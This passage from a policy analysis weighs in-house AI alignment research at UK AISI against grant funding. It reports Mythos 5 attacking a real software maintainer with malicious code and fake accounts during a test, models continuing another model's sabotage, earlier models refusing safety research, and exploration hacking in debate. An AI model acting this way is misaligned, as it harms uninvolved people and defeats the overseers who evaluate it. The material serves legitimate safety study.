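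The restriction makes it hard to say what Canada's million added. If the four proposals were good enough to win anyway, it mostly freed other funders' money for projects elsewhere. If they weren't, Canadian researchers got grants ahead of stronger foreign applicants. Canada also got cheap access to UK AISI's alignment and control specialists, who could review the proposals and support the teams. Canada's institute has no such staff, so Canada would have struggled to provide this help itself. However, some of what the specialists learn from Canadian projects stays at UK AISI.

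### Known risks first

Papernot and Régis said at a webinar in early 2025 that the programme would begin with known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes, misinformation, privacy and discrimination, rather than the possibility that AI much more intelligent than people could threaten humanity's survival. They also ruled out research on AI's energy use to keep the programme focused (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*).

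Both co-directors tied safety to adoption. Régis argued that people won't use AI unless they think it is safe, which implies that the harms they already see should come first. Canada also had researchers working on disinformation and privacy, and a one-year grant of C$100,000 can more easily produce a useful deepfake detector than progress on scalable oversight.

The argument against waiting is that alignment research takes years, so a government that starts once the danger is obvious may get its answers too late. Current and long-term risks have also become harder to separate. When AI agents broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026, they caused immediate trouble and were also an early, fairly mild case of people losing control of AI.

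CIFAR never excluded alignment research altogether. By March 2026 it had announced awards for 24 projects. The last column of the table counts those that are clearly about making AI systems do what people intend, judging by CIFAR's short descriptions.

| Announced | Award | Projects | Money | Clearly alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | First Catalyst projects | 10 | C$1m | 3 |
| November 2025 | Solution Networks | 2 | C$1.4m | 0 |
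| February 2026 | Alignment Project | 4 | C$660,000 for the first year | 4 |
| March 2026 | Sociotechnical Catalyst projects | 8 | Over C$1m | 1 |
| Total | | 24 | Over C$4m | 8 |

The three projects from the first round are Hadfield's, McIlraith's and one by Bengio on finding the hidden reasons behind what a language model writes. The March 2026 project uses voting methods from economics to let communities steer a model's behaviour. Three more projects are borderline: one on automated attacks against models' safeguards, one on keeping programmers in control of AI coding tools, and one on teaching AI agents about social context. Including them would bring the total to 11.

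The titles of CIFAR-funded projects are a poor guide to their subjects. "Performative empathy and deceptive alignment" examines whether a chatbot's show of sympathy leads people to trust it too much in medical settings. Alignment researchers usually use "deceptive alignment" to mean that a model hides its goals during training, which this project does not study.

On the strict count, alignment makes up a third of the projects and about a quarter of the money, or roughly C$1.1 million. More than half of that went through the Alignment Project, a competition that another country designed. In the competitions that CIFAR ran itself, alignment received only about an eighth of the money.

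### Slow spending

CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million in 2025, according to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026). If the C$27 million has to last the same five years as the institute's budget, spending it evenly would mean C$5.4 million a year, more than twice what CIFAR awarded in 2025.

Actual spending was probably even lower, because the C$2.4 million is the full value of the ten Catalyst projects and the two networks, including money for 2026 and 2027. If CIFAR paid it out evenly from the month of each announcement, about C$650,000 would have reached researchers by the end of 2025, or roughly an eighth of an average year's share.

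Some of this delay was unavoidable, since CIFAR had to appoint its co-directors and council before it could fund anyone. The awards also leave out the programme's running costs and perhaps some work at the national institutes. Davidson credited the programme with a safety studio at Mila and a Vector study of 11 AI models, but the 12 awards account for all of the C$2.4 million, so that work must have had other funding. Amii built a five-person safety team in 2025, which *Amii Trust & Safety* (Lefaivre Škopac, 2026) describes as part of its collaboration with CIFAR's programme. If the C$27 million pays for teams like this one, CIFAR is spending faster than its awards suggest and building expertise that will outlast any single grant, though in Edmonton rather than in the ministry.

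CIFAR started slowly, committing only about C$4 million to projects by March 2026, but that means it can still redirect much of the remaining money.

### Bigger decisions in 2026

In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published on 4 June 2026, the government promised the Canadian AI Safety Institute another C$50 million, as much as its original budget, to track emerging risks, advance technical research and evaluate AI models. The commitment didn't divide the money among the ministry, the NRC and CIFAR, and CFJC Today called the whole strategy "light on timelines and details". Tracking risks and evaluating models look more like work for government staff than for grant recipients. In July the institute published its first blog post, with advice on what evaluators should disclose about their tests, which also suggests that it wants to do more of the work itself.

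In September 2026, the federal government said it was investing C$150 million outside CIFAR, in LawZero, and Germany added €100 million (Yoon, 2026, *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?*). Canada's share is more than five times the funding for CIFAR's whole programme and 1,500 times the Catalyst grant that Bengio received in 2025. LawZero's main project is Scientist AI, which the Alignment Project also supports, so this money is largely for alignment.

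The LawZero investment changed Canada's priorities far more than any of CIFAR's calls. It also concentrated the risk, because it depends heavily on one technical approach and one scientist, who also led the report that CIFAR used as its roadmap. CIFAR spreads small sums over two dozen teams with different ideas, most of which could fail without much harm to the programme. An investment as large as LawZero's may be reasonable, because nobody can build and test a new kind of AI system on C$100,000 a year. But the government needs people who can tell whether the work is succeeding, and CIFAR's programme wasn't designed to train civil servants for that.

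A renewed agreement with Britain in October 2026 could help a little. The two governments promised regular exchanges on AI capabilities and testing methods, and said they would explore swapping staff and running coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The statement doesn't mention CIFAR or further alignment grants. If the staff swaps go ahead, Canadian officials could learn directly from UK AISI's researchers, which they can't do by paying CIFAR to fund professors.

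## What in-house researchers do that grantees cannot easily do

The safety case is the main tool UK AISI's alignment team uses, both for its own research and for deciding what to ask of outsiders. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Safety cases at AISI* (August 2024) took this definition from a Ministry of Defence standard. Nobody could yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2024, so the institute planned to write sketches. A sketch fills gaps in the evidence with assumptions, such as the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

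The team uses those assumptions to decide what to work on next. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025), written when the alignment team was new, describes the procedure. The team starts with the claim that a model is safe to use on some range of problems and splits it into smaller claims that would all have to be true. It keeps splitting until it reaches statements someone could try to prove or experiments someone could run. Staff work on some of these subproblems and pay outsiders to work on others, ideally with several groups trying different approaches.

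UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* illustrates the method with the subproblem of finding inputs that would make an apparently well-behaved model act badly. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks can work on this subproblem without following the rest of the safety argument or first understanding the whole network.

### A safety case built on debate

The team's most detailed example is in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which describes a hypothetical AI company with a research agent slightly better than people at its job. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, does what would take people a week or two, and sends back something like a scientific paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. They worry that the agent will sabotage the research, for example by faking data, and they can't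 check all of its work themselves.

Debate is a way of training such an agent. Geoffrey Irving, one of the sketch's four authors and later the institute's chief scientist, proposed it with two colleagues in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judge (or a model that imitates one) picks the winner, which gets the reward. Suppose the agent reports that a new method halves the number of errors. Its opponent might object that the comparison was unfair, and then that one of the test runs used easier questions. The dispute narrows until the judge only has to look at a single file. If lies are harder to defend than the truth, winning debates should teach the agent to be honest, which here means giving correct answers.

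The argument rests on four claims.

| Claim | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to debate about as well as it can | Nobody can show that a model isn't holding back its best arguments |
| An agent that debates this well is honest nearly all the time | Some false arguments are too hard to refute, and judges make mistakes |
| The agent stays honest once people use it | Retraining during use only works where a few errors do little damage |
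| The remaining errors can't add up to serious harm | Subtle sabotage could build up over many runs |

The weakness in the first claim is exploration hacking. Training can only reinforce arguments that a model tries, so a model that knows a decisive objection but doesn't want people to learn it may never raise it. The paper suggests freezing one debater and training its opponent further. If the frozen debater's score hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding much back. The paper acknowledges that it has no reliable way to rule out exploration hacking, and it describes the view that this is the main obstacle as "mostly a hunch". The box for supporting evidence in its diagram is empty.

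The best-known difficulty for the second claim is the obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find in a reasonable time. An example is a proof with a million steps and one mistake. The claim relied on a new form of debate, unpublished at the time, in which a "prover" breaks its answer into smaller claims and an "estimator" says how probable each of them is. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which appeared a month later, proves that an honest prover can always win if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. An honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, with about the same computing effort. If an argument isn't stable, the method gives no answer, which is safe but not very useful.

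The last two claims depend on the setting. Developers keep running debates on the agent's work and retraining the agent, so its error rate should stay low. For example, a hypothetical agent that takes 2,000 actions in a run and gets one in a thousand wrong will take about two bad actions. If sabotage needs ten, the company is fairly safe. The argument fails where a single bad action could be disastrous, and the paper says this probably includes the most dangerous systems. Even where sabotage takes many bad actions, the paper concludes that the argument isn't strong with current techniques.

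Less than three months after the sketch came out, the Alignment Project opened with many of these weaknesses on its list of research questions. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* calls for proofs of when methods like debate work and when they can't. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* poses questions about how training shapes what a model does in new situations, which bears on the first and third claims. The Alignment Project also wanted experiments on whether such methods work in practice, and studies of how debaters with limited reasoning ability would behave.

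Some outsiders have since made progress on these questions. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier theory mostly assumed debaters already knew how the judge would rule, whereas in training they have to learn this from one verdict at a time. In one constructed example, two opposing debaters can get half of their answers wrong, while two that cooperate make at most one mistake however long they continue. The researchers also found that each wrong verdict can cause several wrong answers, and more when the learning problem is harder. This counts against the second claim by Buhl and colleagues, who had expected random judging errors to cancel out over training, although it is a worst-case result.

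In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, studied a problem that the sketch mentions only briefly. A debater can reach the right verdict and still mislead people by choosing which true things to say. In their model, it can slant its statements too slightly to lose the debate, yet convey a lot of hidden information over many rounds.

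Lechner and colleagues list several funders, including ARIA, another British state research agency, but UK AISI is not among them. They cite the prover-estimator paper but not the sketch. Specialists can evidently find some of these problems without the team's sketch or funding.

### Changing direction within weeks

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's staff test what models can do with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. In one such cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, attacked real people who had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code to a software project, created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants.

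Staff had a new simulated test ready by 28 September, when they published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They published their findings on Mythos 5 on 23 October, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*. The full account, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes how they recreated the situation just before the attack, without an internet connection, and changed what the model knew. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. The model then usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm somebody and was out of bounds, but it attacked in every run when they let it carry on with its task. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs.

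A grant competition like the Alignment Project's, which took months to announce its winners, couldn't have responded this fast. A team that already had a grant might have wanted to help, but UK AISI would have been paying it to meet milestones on something else. A funder could keep a small emergency budget, but it would still need to find people with time to do the work.

### Working with companies' private information

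*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research if an AI company used them as research assistants. One was a version of Claude Opus 4.5 that Anthropic hadn't yet released. The researchers found no sabotage, though two of the models often refused to help with certain safety research. They warn that they could have missed a model that sabotages work only when it is confident of getting away with it.

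Staff could read the Anthropic models' full chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This is valuable when looking for sabotage, because a model may write down a plan that doesn't show in its finished work. Staff didn't have the same access to OpenAI's GPT-5, so even a government institute sees only what each company agrees to show it.

The investigation of the July incident required even more trust. UK AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could read the complete transcripts, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed. A university team with students and foreign partners might struggle to get similar terms. But UK AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for a separate review. METR's involvement is welcome because the institute was investigating an accident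 in its own test. It also shows that researchers don't have to be civil servants to see confidential material.

Private access also has a political drawback. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that when a company refuses to let the institute test a model before release, no one has to tell Parliament or the public. An institute that depends on companies' goodwill may prefer to keep quiet about a refusal.

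Being part of government probably helps researchers more with access to the state's own secrets than with access to companies'. UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre and other national security bodies, and its research agenda leaves out some methods and aims because they are sensitive. An outside researcher without security clearance couldn't do that work, though little of it seems to be about alignment.

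### Advice while the text is still open

Irving led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he started at the institute in April 2024. Within days, colleagues asked him to help with the wording of the Seoul Commitments to get the technical details right, according to his *Reflections on AISI*. AI companies made these voluntary safety promises at the summit in Seoul that May. Irving writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he travelled there with the British delegation.

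Officials could ask Irving about the draft because he was already a colleague. A grantee could have commented on it too, as governments often ask professors for advice, but officials would have had to know whom to call and feel able to share a text they were still negotiating. Outsiders have little evidence of how much difference such advice makes. Irving writes that he saw many cases of technical research informing important policy choices, but that much of this happened behind the scenes.

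Advising also takes time away from research. Irving estimates that at first about 80% of his technical advising was on one narrow subject, safety cases, and 20% was on broader questions. By the end, about 20% was on a narrow subject, which was now alignment, and 80% was on broader questions. A grant protects researchers from this because Whitehall officials cannot ask grantees to interrupt their research to read a draft.

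### Keeping the same people on a problem

Staff published the first results of their sabotage tests in November 2025. By April 2026 they had extended the tests to newer models, including unreleased versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. They had also added a test in which a model takes over a task that another model has begun to sabotage, and most models sometimes continued the sabotage. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* also reports that the two newest models almost never refused to help with safety research, though earlier models often had. Such changes are easier to spot when one group keeps running similar tests.

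The experience was useful again after the July incident. Four of the five people who wrote the case study also helped investigate Mythos 5. For the simulations, they used the institute's version of Petri, the testing tool they had adapted for the sabotage tests.

A long grant can provide much of the same continuity. The ELLIS Institute's two-year grant will last longer than the gap between the first sabotage tests and the Mythos 5 investigation. Employment has no fixed end date, but people still leave, as Irving did in 2026 to found the nonprofit Resolution.

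### What employing researchers costs

AI companies can pay experienced researchers far more than the civil service does, often including shares. A government institute therefore has to find people who care enough about the work to accept less. Irving says he moved because progress on safety was too slow and few senior researchers worked close to policy. He had also felt uneasy at AI companies, where safety research can also speed up AI development. Low pay limits hiring at universities too, but a grant can fund a professor who would never give up a permanent post to become a civil servant.

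UK AISI hired quickly at first, even though public bodies usually have to advertise posts openly and run security checks, which makes slow hiring a common complaint about government. The institute took on 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024, and had more than 30 by May 2024. Irving started there four months after leaving DeepMind, but he spent that time travelling with his family and doing some mathematics, so the gap isn't evidence of slow hiring. He thinks that government friction at the institute has eased in many ways, because the institute gained more freedom by producing good results. Experienced research leaders are probably harder to find, and he ended his account by asking them to apply for his job.

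A more serious drawback is that a small team has limited expertise. UK AISI's alignment team began with honesty, debate and mathematical guarantees, a sensible choice for a group that included one of debate's inventors, but these interests also shaped what it asked outsiders to study. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* says its list has many questions on debate and related methods largely because staff and their collaborators had worked on them, and that this should not be read as a ranking. Pfau argues that other training methods would need many of the same pieces, such as evidence that a model isn't holding back. This is true of work on exploration hacking but less so of work on obfuscated arguments, which matter mainly if developers use debate. Irving doesn't think any single approach to alignment is very likely to work, which is a good reason to fund more approaches than one team can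 pursue.

### Which of this needs a government?

When Irving left DeepMind, he believed that most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside AI companies, which have the largest models and the most computing power. He now calls this "a bad take". He thinks company safety teams tend to choose from a fairly narrow set of approaches, and that independent researchers may find others that work. He concludes that some of UK AISI's work is good because the institute is part of the government, and some because it is an independent organisation full of talented people.

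He doesn't sort the institute's output into these two groups, but the cases above allow a rough attempt.

| Work | Did it need a government institute? | Could a grant have paid for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Debate safety case sketch | No | Yes |
| Prover-estimator debate | No | Yes |
| Sabotage tests on unreleased models | It probably helped with access | Yes, if the companies agreed |
| Investigation of the July incident | Partly, since the institute ran the test that went wrong | An outside review, but hardly the first response |
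| Wording of the Seoul Commitments | Yes | Hardly |

The two pieces of alignment theory depended least on government. When they worked on the sketch, Buhl was also at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, and Pfau was also at New York University. Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind led the work on prover-estimator debate. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists other safety case papers that the institute's staff wrote with people from outside organizations such as the nonprofit Redwood Research.

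The work that benefited most from being done in government came largely from outside the alignment team. UK AISI lists Souly and colleagues' sabotage tests under its Red Team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, and Irving helped with the Seoul Commitments before the alignment team existed. Grantees could therefore have produced most of the alignment team's published research.

It is less certain that grantees would have produced the sketch. Universities reward researchers for solving problems, and a sketch with missing evidence is mainly a list of unsolved ones. UK AISI could have commissioned one, but then the people who best understood the gaps in the evidence would have worked outside the institute.

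## What grants buy: a wider range of researchers and other funders' money

UK AISI would have struggled to hire the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who hold named chairs at their universities. A grant paid for some of their time while they kept their jobs. Companies, charities and foreign governments can also share the cost of grants, but they would be unlikely to help pay a British ministry's staff. Whether these advantages make grants good value depends on what a year of research costs and how much of the work would have gone ahead without the grants.

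### Economists, physicists and statisticians

In its notice *The Alignment Project*, the UK government asked for help from researchers "who may have never considered this topic before". Hilton (2025) explained in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* that UK AISI's alignment team had deliberately chosen areas it thought the AI safety community underrated.

Twelve funded projects that UK AISI, the researchers or their institutions have publicised give some idea of who answered the call. Most have already been mentioned, but another is a study of misalignment and trust in people's dealings with AI systems by the economists Alex Smolin of Toulouse and Piotr Dworczak of Northwestern University, according to TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026).

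| Main field | Projects | Leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 2 | Bergemann and Morris; Smolin and Dworczak |
| Physics | 2 | Silverstein and Ganguli; Kahn |
| Statistics, engineering and management science | 4 | Van Roy; Duchi; Jiang; Kong |
| Computer science and AI | 4 | The ELLIS team; Jin; LawZero; Arcadia Impact |

Eight of the twelve projects have leaders from outside computer science. The projects span at least five of the eight countries that received grants: the United States, Canada, Germany, France and Britain. The twelve aren't a random sample, though. A university is more likely to publicise a famous professor's grant than a young researcher's, and UK AISI chose its three examples to show how varied the projects were.

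Some of the people from other fields also had experience with AI. Surya Ganguli and John Duchi had studied machine learning for many years before the Alignment Project existed, so the step to alignment was fairly short. Grants for at least four of the twelve projects went to people who already worked on AI safety, including all three leaders of the ELLIS project. The clearest newcomers are the economists and the particle physicist Yonatan Kahn. This evidence suggests that the fund did bring in people from outside the field, but that they received only perhaps a third of the grants.

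UK AISI might have been able to hire some of these people instead, since it has employed Oxford professors as part-time research directors. But that arrangement works best for people who live within an hour of London by train. It would also be odd to employ an auction theorist permanently before anybody knows whether auction theory helps with alignment. A grant lets an institute try out a discipline and stop if it doesn't help.

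Conferences are a cheaper way to attract newcomers. In the autumn of 2025, UK AISI held one in London for people experienced in alignment and people new to it, as Irving (2025) announced on social media. A conference can start a collaboration, but it can't fund a postdoctoral researcher to continue it. A single grant may not keep newcomers in the field either. An economist who spends a year on alignment and can't get more money will probably go back to economics. By August 2026, UK AISI's website for *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme that year as unlikely.

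### From £15 million to £27 million

On 27 November 2025, Irving appealed publicly for money. He wrote that the alignment team had found about 100 very promising proposals and needed another £13 million to £17 million to fund them. The planned date for notifying applicants had already passed, which supports the suspicion that some decisions were late because the fund was still looking for money.

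By February it had raised another £12 million, between 70% and 90% of what Irving had asked for. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of this. The other new backers were Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy. UK AISI announced an amount only for OpenAI, and Canada had announced its own contribution, so the rest can be divided only roughly.

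| Source | Amount | Share of £27m |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | £5.6m | 21% |
| Other money added after the launch | About £6.4m | 24% |
| Canada | About £0.55m | 2% |
| UK government and all other launch partners | About £14.5m | 54% |

If none of the later money came from British taxpayers, the UK government paid at most a little over half, and each pound it spent came with at least about 80p from other funders. Its share could be much lower, because the last row also covers Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and several other private backers. But that row also includes UKRI and ARIA, which spend British public money.

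That ratio overstates the fund's effect if the partners would have paid for similar research anyway. OpenAI and Microsoft could already do so through the AI Safety Fund, which is run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they helped found. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reported awards of more than $5 million to 11 recipients, an average of about £340,000 each, which is not far below the Alignment Project's average. But many of those awards were for work on other problems, such as biosecurity, so even moving money from that fund to the Alignment Project would have increased alignment research.

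### Why other funders used UK AISI's shortlist

A company that wants to fund outside research first has to find good projects. For the Alignment Project, this meant reading up to a million words of outlines and then reviewing the full applications. OpenAI joined after UK AISI's staff had done most of this. OpenAI said it trusted UK AISI with the money because there was already a pool of expert-reviewed proposals and a process in place. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, helped administer the grant.

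An advantage of having researchers in a grant-making institute is that other funders can use their reviews at almost no extra cost. A philanthropic fund with two employees could hardly judge a proposal in complexity theory, but it could pay for one that UK AISI had already checked.

However, researchers have fewer chances when funders share a shortlist. Someone with an unusual idea can be turned down by four of five separate funders and still get money. If all five rely on the same reviewers, one rejection may rule out all of them. OpenAI wrote that the field needs "uncorrelated" work, meaning ideas that won't all fail for the same reason, and giving money through an existing shortlist seems somewhat ill-suited to finding it. Pooling money probably helped in this case because many good proposals were waiting, but it would be a poor model for funding a whole field.

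### Companies paying for research on their own products

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services all back the fund, and all develop AI models or sell access to them. Some of the research bears directly on these products. If the ELLIS team shows that a company's model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested, customers and regulators will want to know why the company hadn't found this out. The obvious objection to letting the companies help pay is that they have a stake in the results.

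Evidence from medicine is a reason to take the objection seriously. The Cochrane review *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) found that studies of drugs and medical devices more often favoured the product in their conclusions when its manufacturer had sponsored them. But a drug company usually picks the question and may run the trial and keep the data, whereas OpenAI put its money into a pool, alongside more than a dozen other backers, for projects that academics had designed.

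OpenAI's main answer was that its money did not influence the selection. The timing mostly supports this. Applicants had finished their full proposals by October 2025, and the fund was still short of money in late November, so they couldn't have shaped their proposals to please OpenAI, which hadn't joined yet. But Anthropic and Amazon had been backers from the start, and UK AISI had told applicants that some funders might also score proposals themselves.

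The advisory board also has links to AI companies. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* pointed out that one adviser, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board. The government's announcement of OpenAI's gift listed him only as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Another adviser, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind. According to UK AISI, the advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus, which matters more than a vote on any single grant. Kolter is a leading researcher on attacks against AI models, and it would be hard to find a full board of experts with no ties to AI companies. But the government could easily have mentioned his OpenAI board seat in its announcement.

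Fear of losing a backer could also influence which projects the fund chooses. OpenAI's contribution covers about 12 projects at £450,000 each. A fund that wants the same money next year has a reason to avoid work that would embarrass OpenAI, even if nobody there asks it to. UK AISI already depended on the same companies for access to their models, and the gift added to that dependence.

A separate complaint is that the public is paying for something the companies should pay for themselves. They need aligned models to sell, and £27 million is little to any of them. OpenAI replies that its own staff concentrate on research that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power, and that AI companies have no particular advantage in many other kinds of work. The UK government quoted Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, as saying that no organisation would solve the hardest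 problems alone. That is a good argument for independent researchers, but it doesn't explain why taxpayers should pay for half of them. A levy on AI companies would also give the researchers more independence than a voluntary gift. Without such a levy, refusing OpenAI's money would have meant roughly a dozen fewer projects, which seems a lot to give up to avoid a risk that the other backers and the timing had already reduced.

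### What £450,000 buys

If the £27 million includes the £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services, the average without them is about £370,000 per project rather than £450,000.

The credits were probably extra. UK AISI told applicants in August 2025 that it had £15 million to distribute and described a "substantial compute budget" separately. In Canada, Amii (2026) listed computing resources on top of the money that its two winners received. But Irving's appeal suggests a lower average. If £28 million to £32 million would have funded about 100 proposals, they cost roughly £300,000 each, well below £450,000. The winners may have been the more expensive proposals, or the £27 million may include credits or investments in companies. The average is therefore between £370,000 and £450,000, more likely near the top.

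The next table compares what £450,000 would buy at a university and at the institute. It uses the earlier estimate of £100,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher, including the university's overheads. In 2025, UK AISI advertised salaries of £65,000 to £145,000 a year for researchers and engineers, depending on seniority. The table adds a rough allowance of 35% to these salaries for pension contributions, national insurance and office costs.

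| Researcher | Cost per year | Years that £450,000 buys |
|---|---|---|
| University postdoctoral researcher | £100,000 | 4.5 |
| Junior UK AISI researcher, paid £70,000 | About £95,000 | 4.8 |
| Mid-level UK AISI researcher, paid £110,000 | About £150,000 | 3 |
| Senior UK AISI researcher, paid £145,000 | About £195,000 | 2.3 |

A postdoctoral researcher costs about as much as a junior member of UK AISI's staff and a third less than a mid-level one. The figures are rough, so these differences are too small to decide between grants and hiring. A grant can also buy senior advice cheaply, because the most productive person on it may be a professor whose salary the university mostly pays.

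Some grants were probably better value than the table suggests. The ELLIS Institute said its grant would fully support five full-time researchers for two years, or ten researcher-years. Since the maximum grant was £1 million, each researcher-year would cost at most £100,000.

Hiring has costs beyond pay. UK AISI's £66 million budget comes to roughly £600,000 for each of its 100 or so technical staff, because the budget also covers computing, support staff and grants. An extra researcher would cost much less than that, but would use some of the institute's computers and a manager's time.

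Grants also take up sponsors' and applicants' time. Monthly calls with 60 projects take sponsors about 700 hours a year, which is less than half of one person's working time. If each outline took three days to write and each full application another ten, applicants spent about 15 working years on the competition, most of it on proposals that failed. That is about 6% of the 270 years of postdoctoral work that £27 million would buy. The share would have been much higher if UK AISI had asked all 800 applicants for full proposals.

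### The first results

Funded researchers had released at least two papers by September 2026, and both point to problems with current ways of building AI systems.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* tests a method that developers hope will make good behaviour carry over to situations that training never covered. Before the final tuning, they train a model on many documents about how it should behave. Researchers at the nonprofit Arcadia Impact and elsewhere tried this in an invented world where a model assigns ships to trade routes. The documents taught it to follow a charter of seven rules, even when breaking them would be more profitable.

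They then tuned the model on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13%. In conversation, both versions expressed much the same preference for rules over profit, so a tester who only asked questions would have missed the change.

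The researchers also left two of the seven rules out of the final tuning. The largest model they tested followed these two rules 53% of the time if it had read about the charter earlier and 19% if it hadn't. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The method helped somewhat, but a developer couldn't rely on it for rules that a model had read about and never practised. The researchers acknowledge that companies may use better versions of the method than outsiders can reproduce, and they call for companies to be more open about it. The paper is one piece of evidence that company money hasn't kept the fund's researchers from publishing unwelcome results.

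The other paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), came from Ben Van Roy's group at Stanford. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy studied what happens when a highly capable AI system pursues a fixed goal that only approximates what people want. They compared two baselines. A robot that acts at random will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with a random goal would rearrange the world to achieve it, which would probably be disastrous. They called a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two baselines.

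If a designer can describe their preferences only in a message of *k* bits, the goal they give a system can't contain more than *k* bits of information about those preferences. Marklund and colleagues use this limit to prove that, under certain conditions, a goal judged purely by outcomes leads to catastrophe unless *k* is impractically large. The danger comes from the system's competence, so limiting its abilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

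The proof covers goals that stay fixed. It doesn't apply if a developer keeps correcting the goal, or trains a system only to imitate what people do. It also assumes that most possible outcomes are close to worthless by human standards. People who disagree about the danger from AI may well disagree about that too, but a precise statement of the conditions gives them something definite to argue about.

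Neither result came from newcomers such as the economists. It's too early to judge the newcomers by this, because the grants had been running for less than a year and economists often take several years to publish a paper.

### Would the research have happened anyway?

Van Roy's paper appeared in March 2026, a month after the government announced the grants and at most about four months after his group could have heard it would get one. The researchers thank UK AISI and the Huxley Foundation but don't mention the Alignment Project by name. A paper with this much mathematics usually takes longer than four months, so they probably started it before they had the money. The grant may have helped them finish it, or it may be paying mainly for later work.

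Several other grantees also had other funders. LawZero started in June 2025 with support from philanthropists, and the Canadian and German governments later promised it far more than any Alignment Project grant. Coefficient Giving also funded the midtraining study. Bei Jiang and Linglong Kong held research chairs that CIFAR supports, and CIFAR funded their grants with money from its existing safety budget that would otherwise have gone to other safety projects in Canada.

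*The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011), by the economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren, is the best-known study of whether grants lead to additional research. It uses applications from 1980 to 2000 to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Successful applicants usually publish more than unsuccessful ones, but they may have been better scientists to begin with. Jacob and Lefgren therefore compared applicants who scored just above and just below the funding line, since these were probably about equally good. They also corrected for the few proposals that got money despite scoring on the wrong side of the line.

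A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one extra publication over the next five years, a 7% increase on the roughly 14 papers researchers would have published without it. Jacob and Lefgren attributed this small effect to unsuccessful applicants finding money elsewhere. In a companion study of NIH postdoctoral fellowships, which fund early-career researchers, they found a larger increase of about 20%.

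If the same held for alignment, most of the £27 million would have changed little. But there is reason to expect a better result, because alignment researchers had fewer other funders to apply to than American medical researchers did. Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest philanthropic funder in the area, funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in 2024. The Alignment Project's first round was worth three times that. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme was larger, at £59 million, but it follows one approach. Economists and particle physicists would also have been less likely than AI safety nonprofits to know of other funders.

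Jacob and Lefgren also counted publications, which would miss much of what a fund like this is for. Bergemann and Morris would have written plenty of papers without UK AISI's money, but probably on other subjects. If a grant leads them to write about AI systems instead, it adds to alignment research even if their total output stays the same. Grants to newcomers therefore look the most useful, while grants to well-funded safety groups need a better justification, such as letting them hire people they couldn't otherwise afford. The ELLIS grant's three leaders already worked on AI safety, but the grant may be justified because it pays for five full-time researchers.

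Some established groups may need computing power more than money. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a study by Geodesic Research, had philanthropic support from Coefficient Giving, and UK AISI gave the team access to the Isambard supercomputer in Bristol. The researchers wrote that the work was possible only because of this access. Few groups of that kind could get access to a supercomputer from anyone else, so the claim is plausible, even though acknowledgements tend to be generous.

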